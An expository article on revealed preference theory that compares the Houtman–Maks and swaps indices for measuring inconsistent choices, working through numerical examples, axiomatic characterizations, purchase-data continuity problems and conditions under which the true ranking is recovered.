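# Best-fitting preference rankings for inconsistent choices, by the Houtman–Maks and swaps indices

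## Contradictory choices and the ranking closest to them

In economics, revealed preference theory infers what people prefer from what they choose. Paul Samuelson started it in 1938 by showing that economists could discuss rational choice using only observable data, without appealing to utility (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, *GARP for Kids*, 2001). The simplest version of the theory assumes that a person ranks the possible options and always chooses the highest-ranked one available. Recorded choices often fit no such ranking. For example, if a person chooses x over y, y over z and then z over x, no ranking accounts for all three choices.

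An analyst who still wants a ranking can look for the one closest to the recorded choices, which requires a way to count errors. In *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference* (1985), Houtman and Maks published an algorithm that finds the smallest sets of purchases to delete so that the rest of a consumer's record is consistent; Koo had earlier determined the size of the largest consistent set. The Houtman–Maks index is the share of choices that must be deleted. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), Apesteguia and Ballester proposed the swaps index, which counts the options a person passed over that the ranking places above the one they chose.

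### Menus, observations and cycles

A menu is the set of options available when someone made a choice. An observation is a menu together with the option the person chose from it. A ranking orders all the options from best to worst, with no ties. Data are rationalizable when a single ranking places the chosen option above all others on the menu in every observation.

The three choices above are x from {x,y}, y from {y,z}, and z from {x,z}. To fit all of them, a ranking would have to place x above y, y above z, and z above x. No ranking can do this, because placing x above y and y above z also places x above z. Of the six possible rankings of the three options, x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y each contradict exactly one choice, and the other three contradict two. The first three therefore tie for best fit, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

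Two choices are enough for a contradiction. Someone who takes x from {x,y} and y from {x,y,z} has directly reversed a comparison, since x and y were on both menus. A person may also face the same menu twice and choose differently. A strict ranking has only one best option in each menu, so it cannot rationalize both choices.

This last point can look harsh, since the person may like the two options equally. But a theory that allows unrestricted ties has no content because, as Apesteguia and Ballester point out, total indifference, a "ranking" in which every option is as good as every other, is compatible with any choices. The theory therefore needs some restriction, and the simplest is to allow no ties. This causes a problem, discussed below, when the person really is indifferent.

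### What purchases reveal

Much of this literature concerns shoppers. A shopper's menu is a budget, meaning every bundle of goods that would have cost no more than the shopper spent, at the prices of the time. Buying one bundle when another was affordable reveals a preference for the one bought. The preference is strict if the other bundle was cheaper, because the shopper could have bought it and had money left for more of some good.

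Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, give a numerical example with two goods. At prices of 2 and 1, a shopper buys four units of each good, (4,4), for 12. Two units of the first good and five of the second, (2,5), would have cost 9, so the purchase strictly reveals a preference for (4,4) over (2,5). Later, at prices of 1 and 2, the shopper buys (2,5) for 12. The shopper could have bought (4,4) for the same amount, so this choice contradicts the earlier one.

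The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out every pattern of this kind, however long. It requires that there be no chain of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is revealed strictly preferred to the first. A shopper who maximizes utility obeys GARP, since a violation would give some bundle more utility than itself. Afriat's theorem of 1967, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, establishes the converse, that whenever purchases satisfy GARP, some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them. The function must be increasing because a constant utility function would explain any purchases, which is also why strictness was essential above.

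Houtman and Maks used the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids any cycle among different bundles, even one consisting only of ties. Current work mostly uses the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The two axioms are equivalent when the list of options is finite and rankings are strict, as they are in most of what follows.

### Two ways to count the errors

Suppose the data are a table of frequencies, where f(A,a) is the share of all observations in which the person faced menu A and chose option a from it. The shares add up to one. We can then ask how badly any given ranking P fits the data.

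The Houtman–Maks count adds up the frequency of every observation that P fails to explain, then takes the ranking for which the total is lowest:

HM(f) = minimum over P of Σ f(A,a) × [1 if a is not P's best option in A, 0 if it is]

Finding the ranking that the fewest observations contradict is equivalent to deleting the fewest observations needed to make the rest rationalizable. The remaining observations must agree with some ranking P, so the analyst has to delete exactly the observations that contradict P, and the smallest deletion corresponds to the ranking with the fewest contradictions. The Houtman–Maks index can be expressed as either the share of observations removed or the share kept. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) describes it in words as the smallest fraction removed, but the paper's formula gives the largest fraction kept, so a perfect record scores 1. Subtracting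 either share from 1 gives the other. When the index is the share removed, a perfect record scores 0, as it does under the swaps index.

The swaps count uses the same frequencies but weights each observation by how far down the menu the choice lies:

S(f) = minimum over P of Σ f(A,a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a)

The weight is zero if the person chose P's best option on the menu, and two if they chose P's third-best, because two better options went unchosen. The index gets its name because moving the chosen option to the top would take one swap with each better option. A ranking that attains the minimum is a best-fitting ranking. For this index, Apesteguia and Ballester call it the swaps preference, and it is called the swaps ranking here.

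On menus of two options the two counts are identical, since at most one option can rank above the choice. The cycle at the start of this section, where each observation makes up a third of the data, scores one third on both indices. The counts can differ only on larger menus. Apesteguia and Ballester illustrate the difference with a person whose choices from k options all follow one ranking, except for a small share α of observations in which the person takes an inferior option from the full menu. If that option is the second best, both indices equal α. If it is the worst, Houtman–Maks still gives α, while the swaps index gives α(k − 1), which is nine times as much when there are ten options. They object that Houtman–Maks does not distinguish small mistakes from large ones.

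The complaint is about severity, but the difference in weighting also affects which ranking comes out on top.

### One hundred choices, six rankings

Suppose a person makes 100 choices from four menus built out of three options.

| Menu | x chosen | y chosen | z chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x,y} | 20 | 0 | – |
| {x,z} | 20 | – | 0 |
| {y,z} | – | 9 | 11 |
| {x,y,z} | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The data are not rationalizable, because the choices from {y,z} and from {x,y,z} are split. The next table shows how poorly each of the six candidate rankings fits the data, as a sum of four terms for the menus {x,y}, {x,z}, {y,z} and {x,y,z}, in that order. Dividing by 100 turns the counts into frequencies.

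| Ranking, best to worst | Observations to remove | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0 + 0 + 11 + 10 = 21 | 0 + 0 + 11 + 10 = **21** |
| x, z, y | 0 + 0 + 9 + 10 = **19** | 0 + 0 + 9 + 20 = 29 |
| y, x, z | 20 + 0 + 11 + 30 = 61 | 20 + 0 + 11 + 30 = 61 |
| y, z, x | 20 + 20 + 11 + 30 = 81 | 20 + 20 + 11 + 60 = 111 |
| z, x, y | 0 + 20 + 9 + 40 = 69 | 0 + 20 + 9 + 50 = 79 |
| z, y, x | 20 + 20 + 9 + 40 = 89 | 20 + 20 + 9 + 70 = 119 |

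The columns differ because of the largest menu, {x,y,z}. Under the ranking z, x, y, for instance, all 40 choices from this menu are errors, so it adds 40 to the removal count. It adds 50 to the swaps count, because there was one better option for each of the 30 choices of x and two for each of the 10 choices of y.

The Houtman–Maks index selects the ranking x, z, y, which requires 19 removals, compared with 21 for x, y, z. The swaps index selects x, y, z, which requires 21 swaps, compared with 29 for x, z, y. Both indices put x first by a wide margin but disagree on the order of y and z.

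The two indices order y and z differently because of the ten occasions on which the person chose y from {x,y,z}. With x at the top, these choices are errors whichever of y and z ranks second. Houtman–Maks counts each error as one removal, so the ten choices add 10 to both totals and don't affect the comparison. The order of y and z then depends only on the menu {y,z}, from which the person chose z 11 times and y 9 times. The swaps index counts every higher-ranked option the person passed over, so the same ten choices add 10 if z ranks below y and 20 if z ranks above it. They therefore count as ten more pieces of evidence that y is better than z.

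More generally, the swaps total can be split into pairs of options, as Apesteguia and Ballester do when they discuss computation. Ranking a above b adds one swap for every time the person chose b with a on the menu, whatever else was there. In the example, ranking x above y adds 10 swaps and the reverse adds 50. Ranking x above z adds none and the reverse adds 50. Ranking y above z adds 11, the number of times the person chose z with y available, and the reverse adds 19, with 9 from the small menu and 10 from the large one. The total for any ranking is the sum over its three pairs, so the ranking x, y, z has 10 + 0 + 11 = 21 swaps. The Houtman–Maks index can't be split this way, because choosing y from {x,y,z} counts the same whether one better option was available or two.

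Whether the swaps index is right to use those ten choices depends on why the person did not take x. If the person overlooked x and took the best of what was left, choosing y over z is good evidence of their preference between the two. If they took y because it was at the front of the display on those days, the choice shows the effect of the display. Neither formula distinguishes these explanations, and f(A,a) does not record which one applies.

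The two results also differ in how sensitive they are to changes in the data. If the person had chosen y instead of z on just one of the twenty visits to {y,z}, the split would have been 10 to 10 and Houtman–Maks would have given a tie. The swaps index would have given a tie only if four choices had changed from y to z. However, the swaps result depends on the choices from the large menu. If the person had chosen y there once rather than ten times, and x the other nine times, the swaps index would also have ranked z above y.

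### A number and a ranking

Each index yields a minimum value and a ranking that attains it. The minimum, 0.19 or 0.21 in the example, measures how inconsistent the choices are. The ranking is a candidate welfare ranking, a proposal about which options are better for the person, for use in judging a policy or choosing on that person's behalf. Apesteguia and Ballester set out to obtain both from one calculation, and they treat the ranking as more credible when the minimum is low and with caution when it is high.

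The connection is looser than it sounds. In the example both values are modest, yet the two indices disagree about y and z. The total pools the comparisons on which the data are nearly unanimous with those on which they are evenly split. To know how far to trust a particular comparison one has to look at the cost of reversing it, and the index value does not contain that. (It is also no use comparing 0.19 with 0.21, since one is a share of observations and the other an average number of options passed over, which can exceed one when menus are large.)

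The swaps index can be misleading even when the ranking it gives is correct. Masatlioglu and Vu (2026), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, model people who sometimes deliberate and choose the truly best option, and otherwise choose on impulse, taking each option with a probability proportional to its pull on them. In one example, two people share the true ranking x, y, z and face the same mix of menus. One deliberates 95 percent of the time and is drawn on impulse mainly to z, the worst option. The other deliberates 90 percent of the time and is drawn mainly to y. The swaps ranking is correct for both, but the index is about 0.056 for the person who deliberates more and 0.044 for the one who deliberates less, so the more deliberate person is rated less rational.

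Masatlioglu and Vu take this as a warning against such indices. The swaps index can fairly be defended as a measure of loss, since it was built to measure the severity of errors, and rare bad errors may well do more harm than frequent small ones. But that does little to defend it as a measure of how often somebody chooses rationally, which is what the probability of deliberation describes. In a companion example, where two people deliberate only 60 and 55 percent of the time, the swaps ranking is also wrong, with x, z, y for both.

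Indifference causes a different problem. A person who likes x, y and z equally and picks at random is not irrational by ordinary standards. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, object that the swaps index nevertheless classes uniform random choice as the least rational behavior. If a ranking places j options of a menu above the chosen one, the reversed ranking places all the others above it, so the two counts add up to the size of the menu minus one. Averaged over the choices, at least one of the two rankings therefore has a count no greater than half that sum, and the index, which uses the best-fitting ranking, cannot exceed this bound. Uniform random choice reaches it exactly. On the three two-option menus, the random chooser scores one half, which is worse than the one third scored by a person whose choices form a cycle. All six rankings fit the random chooser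 equally well, so the choice of a best-fitting ranking is arbitrary.

With purchases, the swaps index can have a value even when no utility function fits best. A finite list of options has finitely many rankings, so at least one must fit best. There are infinitely many utility functions over bundles of goods, and Chen and colleagues show that none of them may fit best. For budgets, the swaps index measures the size of the region of affordable bundles that a utility function ranks above the one bought. Suppose a shopper bought (4,4) and then (2,5). Utility functions that rank (4,4) slightly above (2,5) can make this region in the second budget, around (4,4), as small as desired. Since the purchases violate GARP, no continuous and increasing utility function can eliminate the region. The index is therefore zero, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper, but there is no best-fitting utility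 function.

Of the five measures that Chen and colleagues examine, only Houtman–Maks always comes with a best-fitting utility function. A record of purchases has finitely many subsets, so the analyst can always find a largest one that satisfies GARP, and Afriat's theorem supplies a utility function for it. The best-fitting function may not be unique. In the example with two purchases, the analyst discards one, which gives an index of one half. Either purchase can be discarded, and the two options lead to opposite conclusions about which bundle the shopper prefers.

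## What the axioms show about how each index counts errors

The swaps and Houtman–Maks indices can pick different rankings from the same choices, so an analyst needs a reason to prefer one of them. One approach is to list the properties, or axioms, that a measure of inconsistency ought to have, and then work out which formulas satisfy them. Apesteguia and Ballester stated seven axioms and proved that only the swaps index, up to a change of scale, satisfies them all. The Houtman–Maks index satisfies six and fails the one about how much an error in a large menu should count.

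### Four axioms for a weighted count

Suppose a person repeatedly faces the menu {x,y} and chooses y a share p of the time. The errors are the choices of y if x is ranked higher, and the choices of x if y is. Both indices equal the smaller of the two error shares, min(p, 1 − p). Plotted against p, this function is tent-shaped, rising from 0 at p = 0 to ½ at p = ½ and falling back to 0 at p = 1. It has all four of the properties that follow.

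Continuity means that a small change in the frequencies changes the index only a little. If p goes from 0.20 to 0.21, the index goes up by 0.01.

The Rationality axiom requires the index to be zero exactly when the data are rationalizable. The tent reaches zero only at its two ends, where the person always makes the same choice.

Concavity means that pooling two sets of data never gives a lower value than the weighted average of their values: I(αf + (1 − α)g) ≥ αI(f) + (1 − α)I(g). For example, someone who always takes x on weekdays and y at weekends is consistent within each set of days, so each set scores 0, but the pooled record scores 2/7.

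Piecewise linearity means that the possible data sets divide into as many regions as there are rankings, and that the index is linear in the frequencies within each region. The axiom thus ties every data set, however inconsistent, to a particular ranking. The tent, for example, has two straight sides, one for each ranking of x and y.

Apesteguia and Ballester proved that an index satisfies these four axioms if and only if it has the form

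I(f) = minimum over P of Σ f(A,a) × w(P,A,a)

where the weight w(P,A,a) is zero if a is P's best option in A and positive otherwise. They call this the general weighted index. The weights can depend on the menu, the choice and the ranking in any way the analyst likes. Houtman–Maks sets every positive weight to 1, while the swaps index sets it to the number of better options on the menu.

### Three axioms that fix the weights

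The remaining axioms concern how much the index should rise when perfect data change slightly. In the perfect data, a person faces every menu equally often and always follows one ranking. A small fraction of the best choices from one menu is then replaced with an inferior choice.

Under ordinal consistency, how much a choice from a menu raises the index depends only on how the person ranks the options on that menu. Choosing y from {x,y} when x is better raises the index by the same amount whether a third option z ranks above both or below both.

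Disjoint composition lets the analyst split a menu into parts that share only the chosen option and add up the error in each part. The error in choosing z from {x,y,z} equals the total error in choosing z once from {x,z} and once from {y,z}.

Neutrality means that names do not matter. If the analyst swaps the labels "tea" and "coffee" throughout the data, the index stays the same.

The proof that only the swaps index satisfies these seven axioms starts from the perfect data sets, one for each ranking. Piecewise linearity divides the data sets into regions, and each region contains exactly one perfect data set. If a region contained two, linearity would give their mixture an index of zero, because each has an index of zero alone. But no single ranking explains the mixture, so the rationality axiom does not allow its index to be zero.

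The next step assigns a weight to every possible error. Mixing a small share α of the observation (A,a) into the perfect data for P and dividing the resulting index value by α gives the weight w(P,A,a). The rationality axiom makes this weight zero if a is P's best option in A and positive if it is not. Within P's region, linearity makes the index equal to the sum of the observation frequencies, each multiplied by its weight. Outside that region, concavity ensures that P's sum is never below the index. The index is therefore the minimum of these sums over all P, which completes the result for the first four axioms.

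Ordinal consistency then makes each penalty depend only on the order of the options within the menu, and disjoint composition splits the penalty into a sum over pairs, one for each better option passed over. Neutrality means that the penalty for a pair can depend on the positions of the two options in the ranking, but not on which options they are. Ordinal consistency rules out dependence on position too, so taking the third-ranked option over the first carries the same penalty as taking the fifth over the fourth. This is because the other options do not affect the penalty for an error on {x,y}, so the analyst can move them all below x and y without changing the penalty, which puts the pair in first and second place. Every pair therefore has the same penalty K, and the index is K times the swaps index.

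### A sum or a maximum

The Houtman–Maks index satisfies what Apesteguia and Ballester call Houtman–Maks composition instead of disjoint composition. The analyst splits the menu in the same way, but the error counted for the whole menu is the larger of the errors counted for the two parts. This axiom, the first four axioms, neutrality, and a stronger version of ordinal consistency together determine the Houtman–Maks index up to scale.

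The two composition rules explain why the indices' scores differed in the previous section for a person who follows one ranking of k options except for a small share α of choices from the full menu. Repeated splitting reduces the full menu to k − 1 pairs, each containing the chosen option and one other. If the person chose the worst option, all k − 1 pairs are errors, so the sum is k − 1 and the maximum is 1. If the person chose the second best, only the pair with the best option is an error, so the sum and the maximum are both 1.

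This calculation assumes that α is small enough for the original ranking to remain the best fit. As α grows, the two indices also lead to different rankings. Suppose there are three options with the true order x, y, z. The person mistakenly chooses z from the full menu in a share α of all observations, and the remaining, consistent choices are spread equally over the four menus. The swaps ranking stays at x, y, z until α reaches 1/5, and then becomes x, z, y. The Houtman–Maks ranking stays at x, y, z until α reaches 3/7, and then becomes z, x, y. The swaps index changes sooner because it counts each mistaken choice as two pieces of evidence, z over x and z over y. At α = 1/5, the evidence for z over y equals the evidence for y over z from the menu {y,z}.

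Apesteguia and Ballester give two arguments for disjoint composition. The first is that standard welfare economics builds rankings from comparisons between two options, so a measure of welfare loss should do the same. This is the more substantial argument, but it supports comparing options in pairs more clearly than it supports adding the pairs up, since Houtman–Maks composition also works through pairs and then takes the largest. The second argument is about convenience, since the axiom lets the analyst compress the data into a table with one number for each ordered pair of options.

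### The Afriat and Varian indices

Economists who study purchases often measure errors in money instead. For a given budget, a bundle's income cut is the smallest share of the shopper's income that would have to be taken away to make the bundle unaffordable. In the version that Apesteguia and Ballester use, Varian's 1990 index assigns each purchase the largest income cut among the affordable bundles that rank above the one bought, and adds up these values. If every income cut equals 1, this is the Houtman–Maks index. Afriat's 1973 index takes the largest of these values in the whole record instead of their sum.

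| Index | Charge for one observation | How the charges combine | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Number of better options | Sum weighted by frequency | None |
| Houtman–Maks | 1 if any option is better | Sum weighted by frequency | Disjoint composition |
| Varian | Largest income cut among better options | Sum weighted by frequency | Disjoint composition, neutrality |
| Afriat | Largest income cut among better options | Largest single charge | Disjoint composition, neutrality, ordinal consistency, piecewise linearity, continuity |

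Afriat's index fails continuity because it does not depend on how often an error occurs. A mistake that a shopper makes once in a thousand purchases counts as much as one made in every other purchase, so the index jumps as soon as the mistake appears. It is therefore the only one of the four indices that is not a general weighted index.

Income cuts also need not reflect the person's preferences. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that if the best option is also the cheapest on the menu, Varian's index assigns the same error to choosing the second best as to choosing the worst. Afriat's index can even rate a person who chose the worst option as more consistent than one who chose the second best.

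Another common approach counts the pairs of observations that directly contradict each other. This count fails piecewise linearity, has no associated preference ranking, and can misjudge how serious a mistake is. Suppose a person's consistent choices are 70 percent x from {x,y}, and 10 percent each x from {x,z}, y from {y,z} and x from {x,y,z}. Taking y once from the full menu contradicts 80 percent of these choices. Taking z instead contradicts only 30 percent, so it adds less to the count even though z is the worst option.

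### Does counting passed-over options measure welfare loss?

The swaps index, which Apesteguia and Ballester present as a measure of welfare loss, counts the better options a person passed over but does not measure how much better they were. Suppose one patient takes the worst of five nearly identical painkillers, and another takes a useless drug when the only alternative was a cure. The swaps index counts four for the first patient and one for the second, even though the second patient's mistake is much worse. Houtman–Maks counts one for each.

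Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If someone who prefers coffee takes tea from a menu with one coffee, the choice counts as one swap. If the menu lists five almost identical coffees, the same choice counts as five. Disjoint composition makes this unavoidable, and the maximum rule is more sensible here. The swaps count works best as a measure of loss when the options are distinct and fairly evenly spaced in value.

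An analyst who knows more about the options can relax one of the axioms. Without ordinal consistency, the other six characterize the positional swaps index, in which the price of an error depends on the positions of the two options:

minimum over P of Σ f(A,a) × (sum of w(i,j) over the better options in A)

where i is the better option's position in P and j is the position of the chosen one. The price could be the difference in utility between the two positions. In the example of one hundred choices in the previous section, let g be the gap between first and second place and h the gap between second and third. The ranking x, y, z then costs 10g + 11h, and x, z, y costs 10g + 29h. The other four rankings cost more than x, y, z as well, so the swaps ranking stays the same whatever the gaps are. Only the value of the index changes.

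Without neutrality, the other six axioms characterize the non-neutral swaps index, which has a separate weight for each ordered pair of options. It suits an analyst who knows the options' prices or attributes. But the weights affect the best-fitting ranking as well as the measured loss, sometimes in an unwelcome direction. In the same example, ranking y above z adds 11 to the loss and the reverse adds 19. Suppose the analyst thinks choosing z when y is better does twice as much harm as the opposite mistake, and so doubles its weight. Ranking y above z now adds 22, so the best-fitting ranking becomes x, z, y, and the index no longer counts choosing z over y as an error.

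This happens because the index selects the ranking that gives the errors in the record the lowest total weight. Someone who wants to measure harm could avoid the problem by using equal weights to find the ranking, then applying the unequal weights.

The standard measure of the distance between two rankings, the Kemeny–Snell–Bogart metric, counts the pairs of options that they order differently. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) proposes comparing the choices that the rankings would lead to across all menus. With ten options, reversing the top two changes the choice from 256 menus, and reversing the bottom two changes it from only one. The standard metric counts one pair either way. When every menu is equally frequent, the proposed distance between strict rankings is, up to scale, the Houtman–Maks count. The swaps count also gives 256 and 1 in this example,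 because it too is a sum over menus. Both counts lose this sensitivity to position when the data consist only of choices between two options.

### Smallest repairs and separate contradictions

Both indices measure the smallest repair that would make the data consistent. Ribeiro (2023), in *Comparative Rationality*, instead compares the contradictions directly. By his criterion, Ana is at least as rational as Ben if Ben's choices are inconsistent on every group of menus where Ana's are. This leaves many pairs of people unranked, which Ribeiro accepts because he thinks some comparisons are hard.

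His main example is a group of friends choosing among three beers. The table below shows the choices of three of the friends, with names added, and its last two columns give the repair each index requires.

| Friend | {x,y,z} | {x,y} | {y,z} | {x,z} | Removals | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | x | x | z | z | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | x | y | z | z | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | x | x | y | z | 1 | 1 |

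Ana contradicts herself once, by taking x from the full menu and z from {x,z}. Ben does the same, and he also takes y from {x,y}, which conflicts with his taking x from the full menu. Carla shares Ana's contradiction, and her choices from the three small menus form a cycle. Ribeiro's criterion therefore puts Ana above Ben and Carla but does not rank them against each other. Houtman–Maks gives all three the same score, and the swaps index separates Ana from Ben but not from Carla.

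The Houtman–Maks index never reverses a comparison made by Ribeiro's criterion, because whenever the less rational person's choices are consistent on a group of menus, so are the more rational person's. But it often produces ties where the criterion does not. When Ribeiro applied the criterion to choices from a laboratory experiment, every existing index differed from it on at least 20 percent of the comparisons the criterion made.

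Carla's case also shows why someone might prefer the smallest repair. If she had taken x from {x,z}, both her contradictions would have disappeared. When a single slip of attention causes several contradictions, counting each contradiction counts the same slip more than once.

### Random choices that are transitive

Ok and Tserenjigmid object to the swaps index on different grounds. They compare two people who choose at random. One follows the Luce model, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its utility, with utilities of 20, 19 and 18 for x, y and z. This person chooses x over y 51.3 percent of the time, y over z 51.4 percent and x over z 52.6 percent. These tendencies are weak but transitive. The other person's tendencies form a cycle, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x, each 70 percent of the time.

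By the swaps index, the person with the cycle is more rational. Over the three two-option menus, the best ranking for the Luce chooser leaves 0.487 + 0.486 + 0.474, or about 1.45 swaps. The best ranking for the person with the cycle leaves 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.30. That person still rates as more rational when the full menu is added and every menu is equally frequent, whatever they choose from the full menu.

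The disagreement comes from the rationality axiom, under which an index is zero only if one strict ranking explains every choice. Anyone who sometimes takes x and sometimes y from the same menu therefore scores above zero, and concavity raises the score as the split becomes more even. The index thus measures how far the choices are from those of someone who always picks the same best option. The Luce chooser's choices are very far from that person's because the utilities are so close.

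Ok and Tserenjigmid instead first convert random choices into sets of acceptable options. For a number λ between 0 and 1, an option is acceptable if its probability is at least λ times that of the most likely option on the menu. They then check whether a transitive preference, possibly with ties or gaps, explains the acceptable sets, and compare people across all values of λ. The Luce chooser passes at every value, but the person with the cycle fails whenever λ is above 3/7, the ratio of 30 percent to 70 percent, because then only the more likely option in each pair is acceptable.

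This is a better test of whether someone's tendencies fit together, but it cannot replace the swaps index, because among people who never vary their choices it only separates the perfectly consistent from everyone else. Apesteguia and Ballester allow ties in an extension of their index, provided that more of every good always ranks above less. That condition does not restrict how someone ranks options like x, y and z, which are not quantities of anything, so indifference among all of them would again fit any data.

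The objection is strongest when people choose at random because they are indifferent or undecided. If the randomness comes from lapses, a measure of distance from steady choice is more appropriate. Masatlioglu and Vu proved that, in their model of deliberate and impulsive choice, people who deliberate more have a lower swaps index under an added restriction they call Consistency. The reversal in the previous section, where the more deliberate person scored worse, shows that the restriction is needed.

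### Why purchase data force a choice between continuity and accuracy

Chen and colleagues proved that no index for purchase data can be both continuous and accurate. An index is accurate if it is zero exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function explains the purchases. This is the rationality axiom applied to shoppers. An index is continuous if small changes in quantities or prices change it only slightly.

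Two purchases are enough to show the conflict. At prices of 2 and 1, a shopper buys the bundle (4 − 1/(3n), 4 + 2/(3n)), where n is a positive whole number. At prices of 1 and 2, the shopper buys (2,5). Each purchase costs 12. The first bundle would have cost 12 + 1/n at the second prices, more than the shopper spent, so buying (2,5) does not reveal a preference for it over the first bundle. The purchases therefore satisfy GARP for every n, so an accurate index must be zero.

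As n grows, the first bundle approaches (4,4). The previous section showed that a shopper who buys (4,4) and then (2,5) violates GARP, so an accurate index must be positive for those choices. But a continuous index that is zero for every n must also be zero in the limit.

Houtman–Maks is accurate but discontinuous, since it is zero for every n and jumps to one half at (4,4). The Afriat and Varian indices, and the version of the swaps index for purchases, are continuous but inaccurate, since they remain zero at (4,4). Chen and colleagues show that this inaccuracy is limited, because these indices are zero only if arbitrarily small changes to the bundles would make the purchases consistent. Unlike Houtman–Maks, though, they cannot distinguish a shopper with one borderline violation from a shopper with many. But a tiny error in recording a quantity can change the Houtman–Maks index by a whole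 observation. Chen and colleagues find no principled way to choose between the two kinds of index, and warn that results will depend on the choice when many shoppers are near the borderline.

This does not contradict Apesteguia and Ballester, for whom both the swaps and Houtman–Maks indices are continuous and accurate, because they count different changes as small. They fix the list of options and vary only the frequencies, so the bundles (3.99, 4.02) and (4, 4) are separate options, however similar. Replacing one with the other in half the observations moves half of the total frequency, so a jump of one half in the index does not violate continuity.

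Accuracy is compatible with continuity in that setting because there are finitely many rankings. Suppose a sequence of rationalizable data sets approaches a limit. At least one ranking must explain infinitely many of them. Any choice with a positive frequency in the limit also has a positive frequency in the later data sets, so the same ranking explains the limit too. Unlike in the two-purchase example, a sequence of consistent data sets can therefore never approach an inconsistent one. Chen and colleagues show that this property determines whether an index can be both continuous and accurate. The property also holds for purchases, so such indices exist, if the analyst considers only certain families of utility functions, such as those of risk-averse people who maximize expected utility.

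The seven-axiom theorem is also about the finite setting. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) note in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* that Apesteguia and Ballester gave no axioms for the purchase version of their index, which uses volume instead of a count. In Apesteguia and Ballester's own example, a shopper makes two contradictory purchases. If preferences are continuous and increasing and favor mixtures of goods, ranking one bundle above the other leaves a triangle of better bundles with an area of at least 3/256, and the opposite ranking leaves one with an area of at least 10/256. The smaller triangle determines the index.

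Lu and Netzer (2023) show in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice* that if a shopper picks bundles uniformly at random from a budget, on average half the budget is better than the chosen bundle under any preference whose indifference curves have no thickness. When errors are measured by volume, uniformly random purchases therefore fit all such preferences equally well, just as uniformly random choices from a finite menu fit all rankings equally well when better alternatives are counted.

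## What recovery theorems show about finding a person's true preferences

Both indices return at least one best-fitting ranking for any table of choices. Whether a best-fitting ranking is the person's true ranking depends on how the person makes mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the swaps index finds the true ranking if, for every two options, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one. Several standard models of error meet this condition. The condition fails when something other than preference, such as poor visibility or a default, steers most choices toward a worse option, which is impossible to detect from the choices alone.

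### P-monotone data

Suppose a person has a true ranking P but sometimes chooses an option that is not the best on the menu. The data are P-monotone if, for every pair with x above y in P,

Σ f(A,x) ≥ Σ f(A,y), summing over all menus A that contain both x and y

The inequality must be strict if the data include the menu {x,y}.

The hundred choices from the first section are P-monotone if the true ranking is x, y, z, because the pairwise totals favor x over y by 50 to 10, x over z by 50 to 0, and y over z by 19 to 11. They are not P-monotone if the true ranking is x, z, y.

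### Why the swaps ranking is then the true one

The theorem is that if the data are P-monotone, no ranking needs fewer swaps than P. The proof starts from the fact that any other ranking must place some option b directly above an option a that is truly better, because if every neighboring pair agreed with P, the whole ranking would.

Now exchange a and b and leave everything else in place. Since no option lies between them, no other comparison changes. Every choice of b with a on the menu now costs one more swap, and every choice of a with b on the menu costs one fewer. The total therefore changes by

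(frequency of choosing b with a available) − (frequency of choosing a with b available)

P-monotonicity makes this zero or negative. Each exchange corrects one pair and leaves the others unchanged, so repeating the step leads to P without ever raising the swap count. In the example, the ranking z, y, x needs 119 swaps. Exchanging z and y lowers the count to 111, then exchanging z and x lowers it to 61, and finally exchanging y and x lowers it to 21, the minimum.

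For P to be the only swaps ranking, the count has to fall at every step. Apesteguia and Ballester guarantee this by requiring every menu to appear in the data, although their proof uses only the two-option menus. If two options never appear on a menu together, the data contain no direct evidence of their order, and both orders may fit equally well.

P-monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for the swaps index to recover the true ranking. Suppose 40 percent of the observations are x from {x,y}, 40 percent are y from {y,z}, 10 percent are y from {x,y,z} and 10 percent are z from {x,z}. If the true ranking is x, y, z, the data are not P-monotone, because the person sometimes chose z over x and never x over z. The swaps ranking is still x, y, z, since any other ranking contradicts at least one of the two large groups of choices.

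### Models of error that meet the condition

Apesteguia and Ballester show that three families of models always produce P-monotone data. In random-utility models, which include the logit and probit models common in applied economics, the person sees each option's utility with a random error added and picks the option that looks best. Suppose x is better than y, but the errors lead the person to choose y. If the errors on x and y were swapped, the person would choose x, because x would have the error that made y look best as well as a higher utility. The errors for the options on a menu are independent and come from the same distribution, so the swapped errors are just as likely as the original ones. Every case in which the person wrongly chooses y therefore has an equally likely counterpart in which they choose x.

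In trembling-hand models, the person usually chooses the best option but "trembles", or overlooks it, with a probability below one half. After a tremble, the person either picks at random from the remaining options or tries for the second best, with the same chance of overlooking it, and so on down the ranking. With four options and a 40 percent chance of trembling, the first version gives choice probabilities of 60, 13.3, 13.3 and 13.3 percent, from best to worst. The second gives 60, 24, 9.6 and 6.4 percent. In both cases, a worse option is never more likely to be chosen than a better one.

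In costly-control models, the person sets the probability of choosing each option and incurs a cost that depends on those probabilities. The best available probabilities never make a worse option more likely than a better one, because exchanging the two probabilities would raise average utility at the same cost.

In all these models, a person can sometimes choose a worse option over a better one, but the errors are not biased toward any particular option.

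### When Houtman–Maks misses the true ranking

The Houtman–Maks index has no such guarantee for P-monotone data. In the hundred-choice example, it selects the ranking x, z, y because z is chosen from {y,z} 11 times and y only 9. If the true ranking is x, y, z, the selected ranking is wrong even though the data are P-monotone. Apesteguia and Ballester use data with this pattern to show that the index can fail in this way. Chance alone can produce such a split. Someone who prefers y and chooses it from {y,z} 55 percent of the time will still choose z at least 11 times out of 20 in about a quarter of samples.

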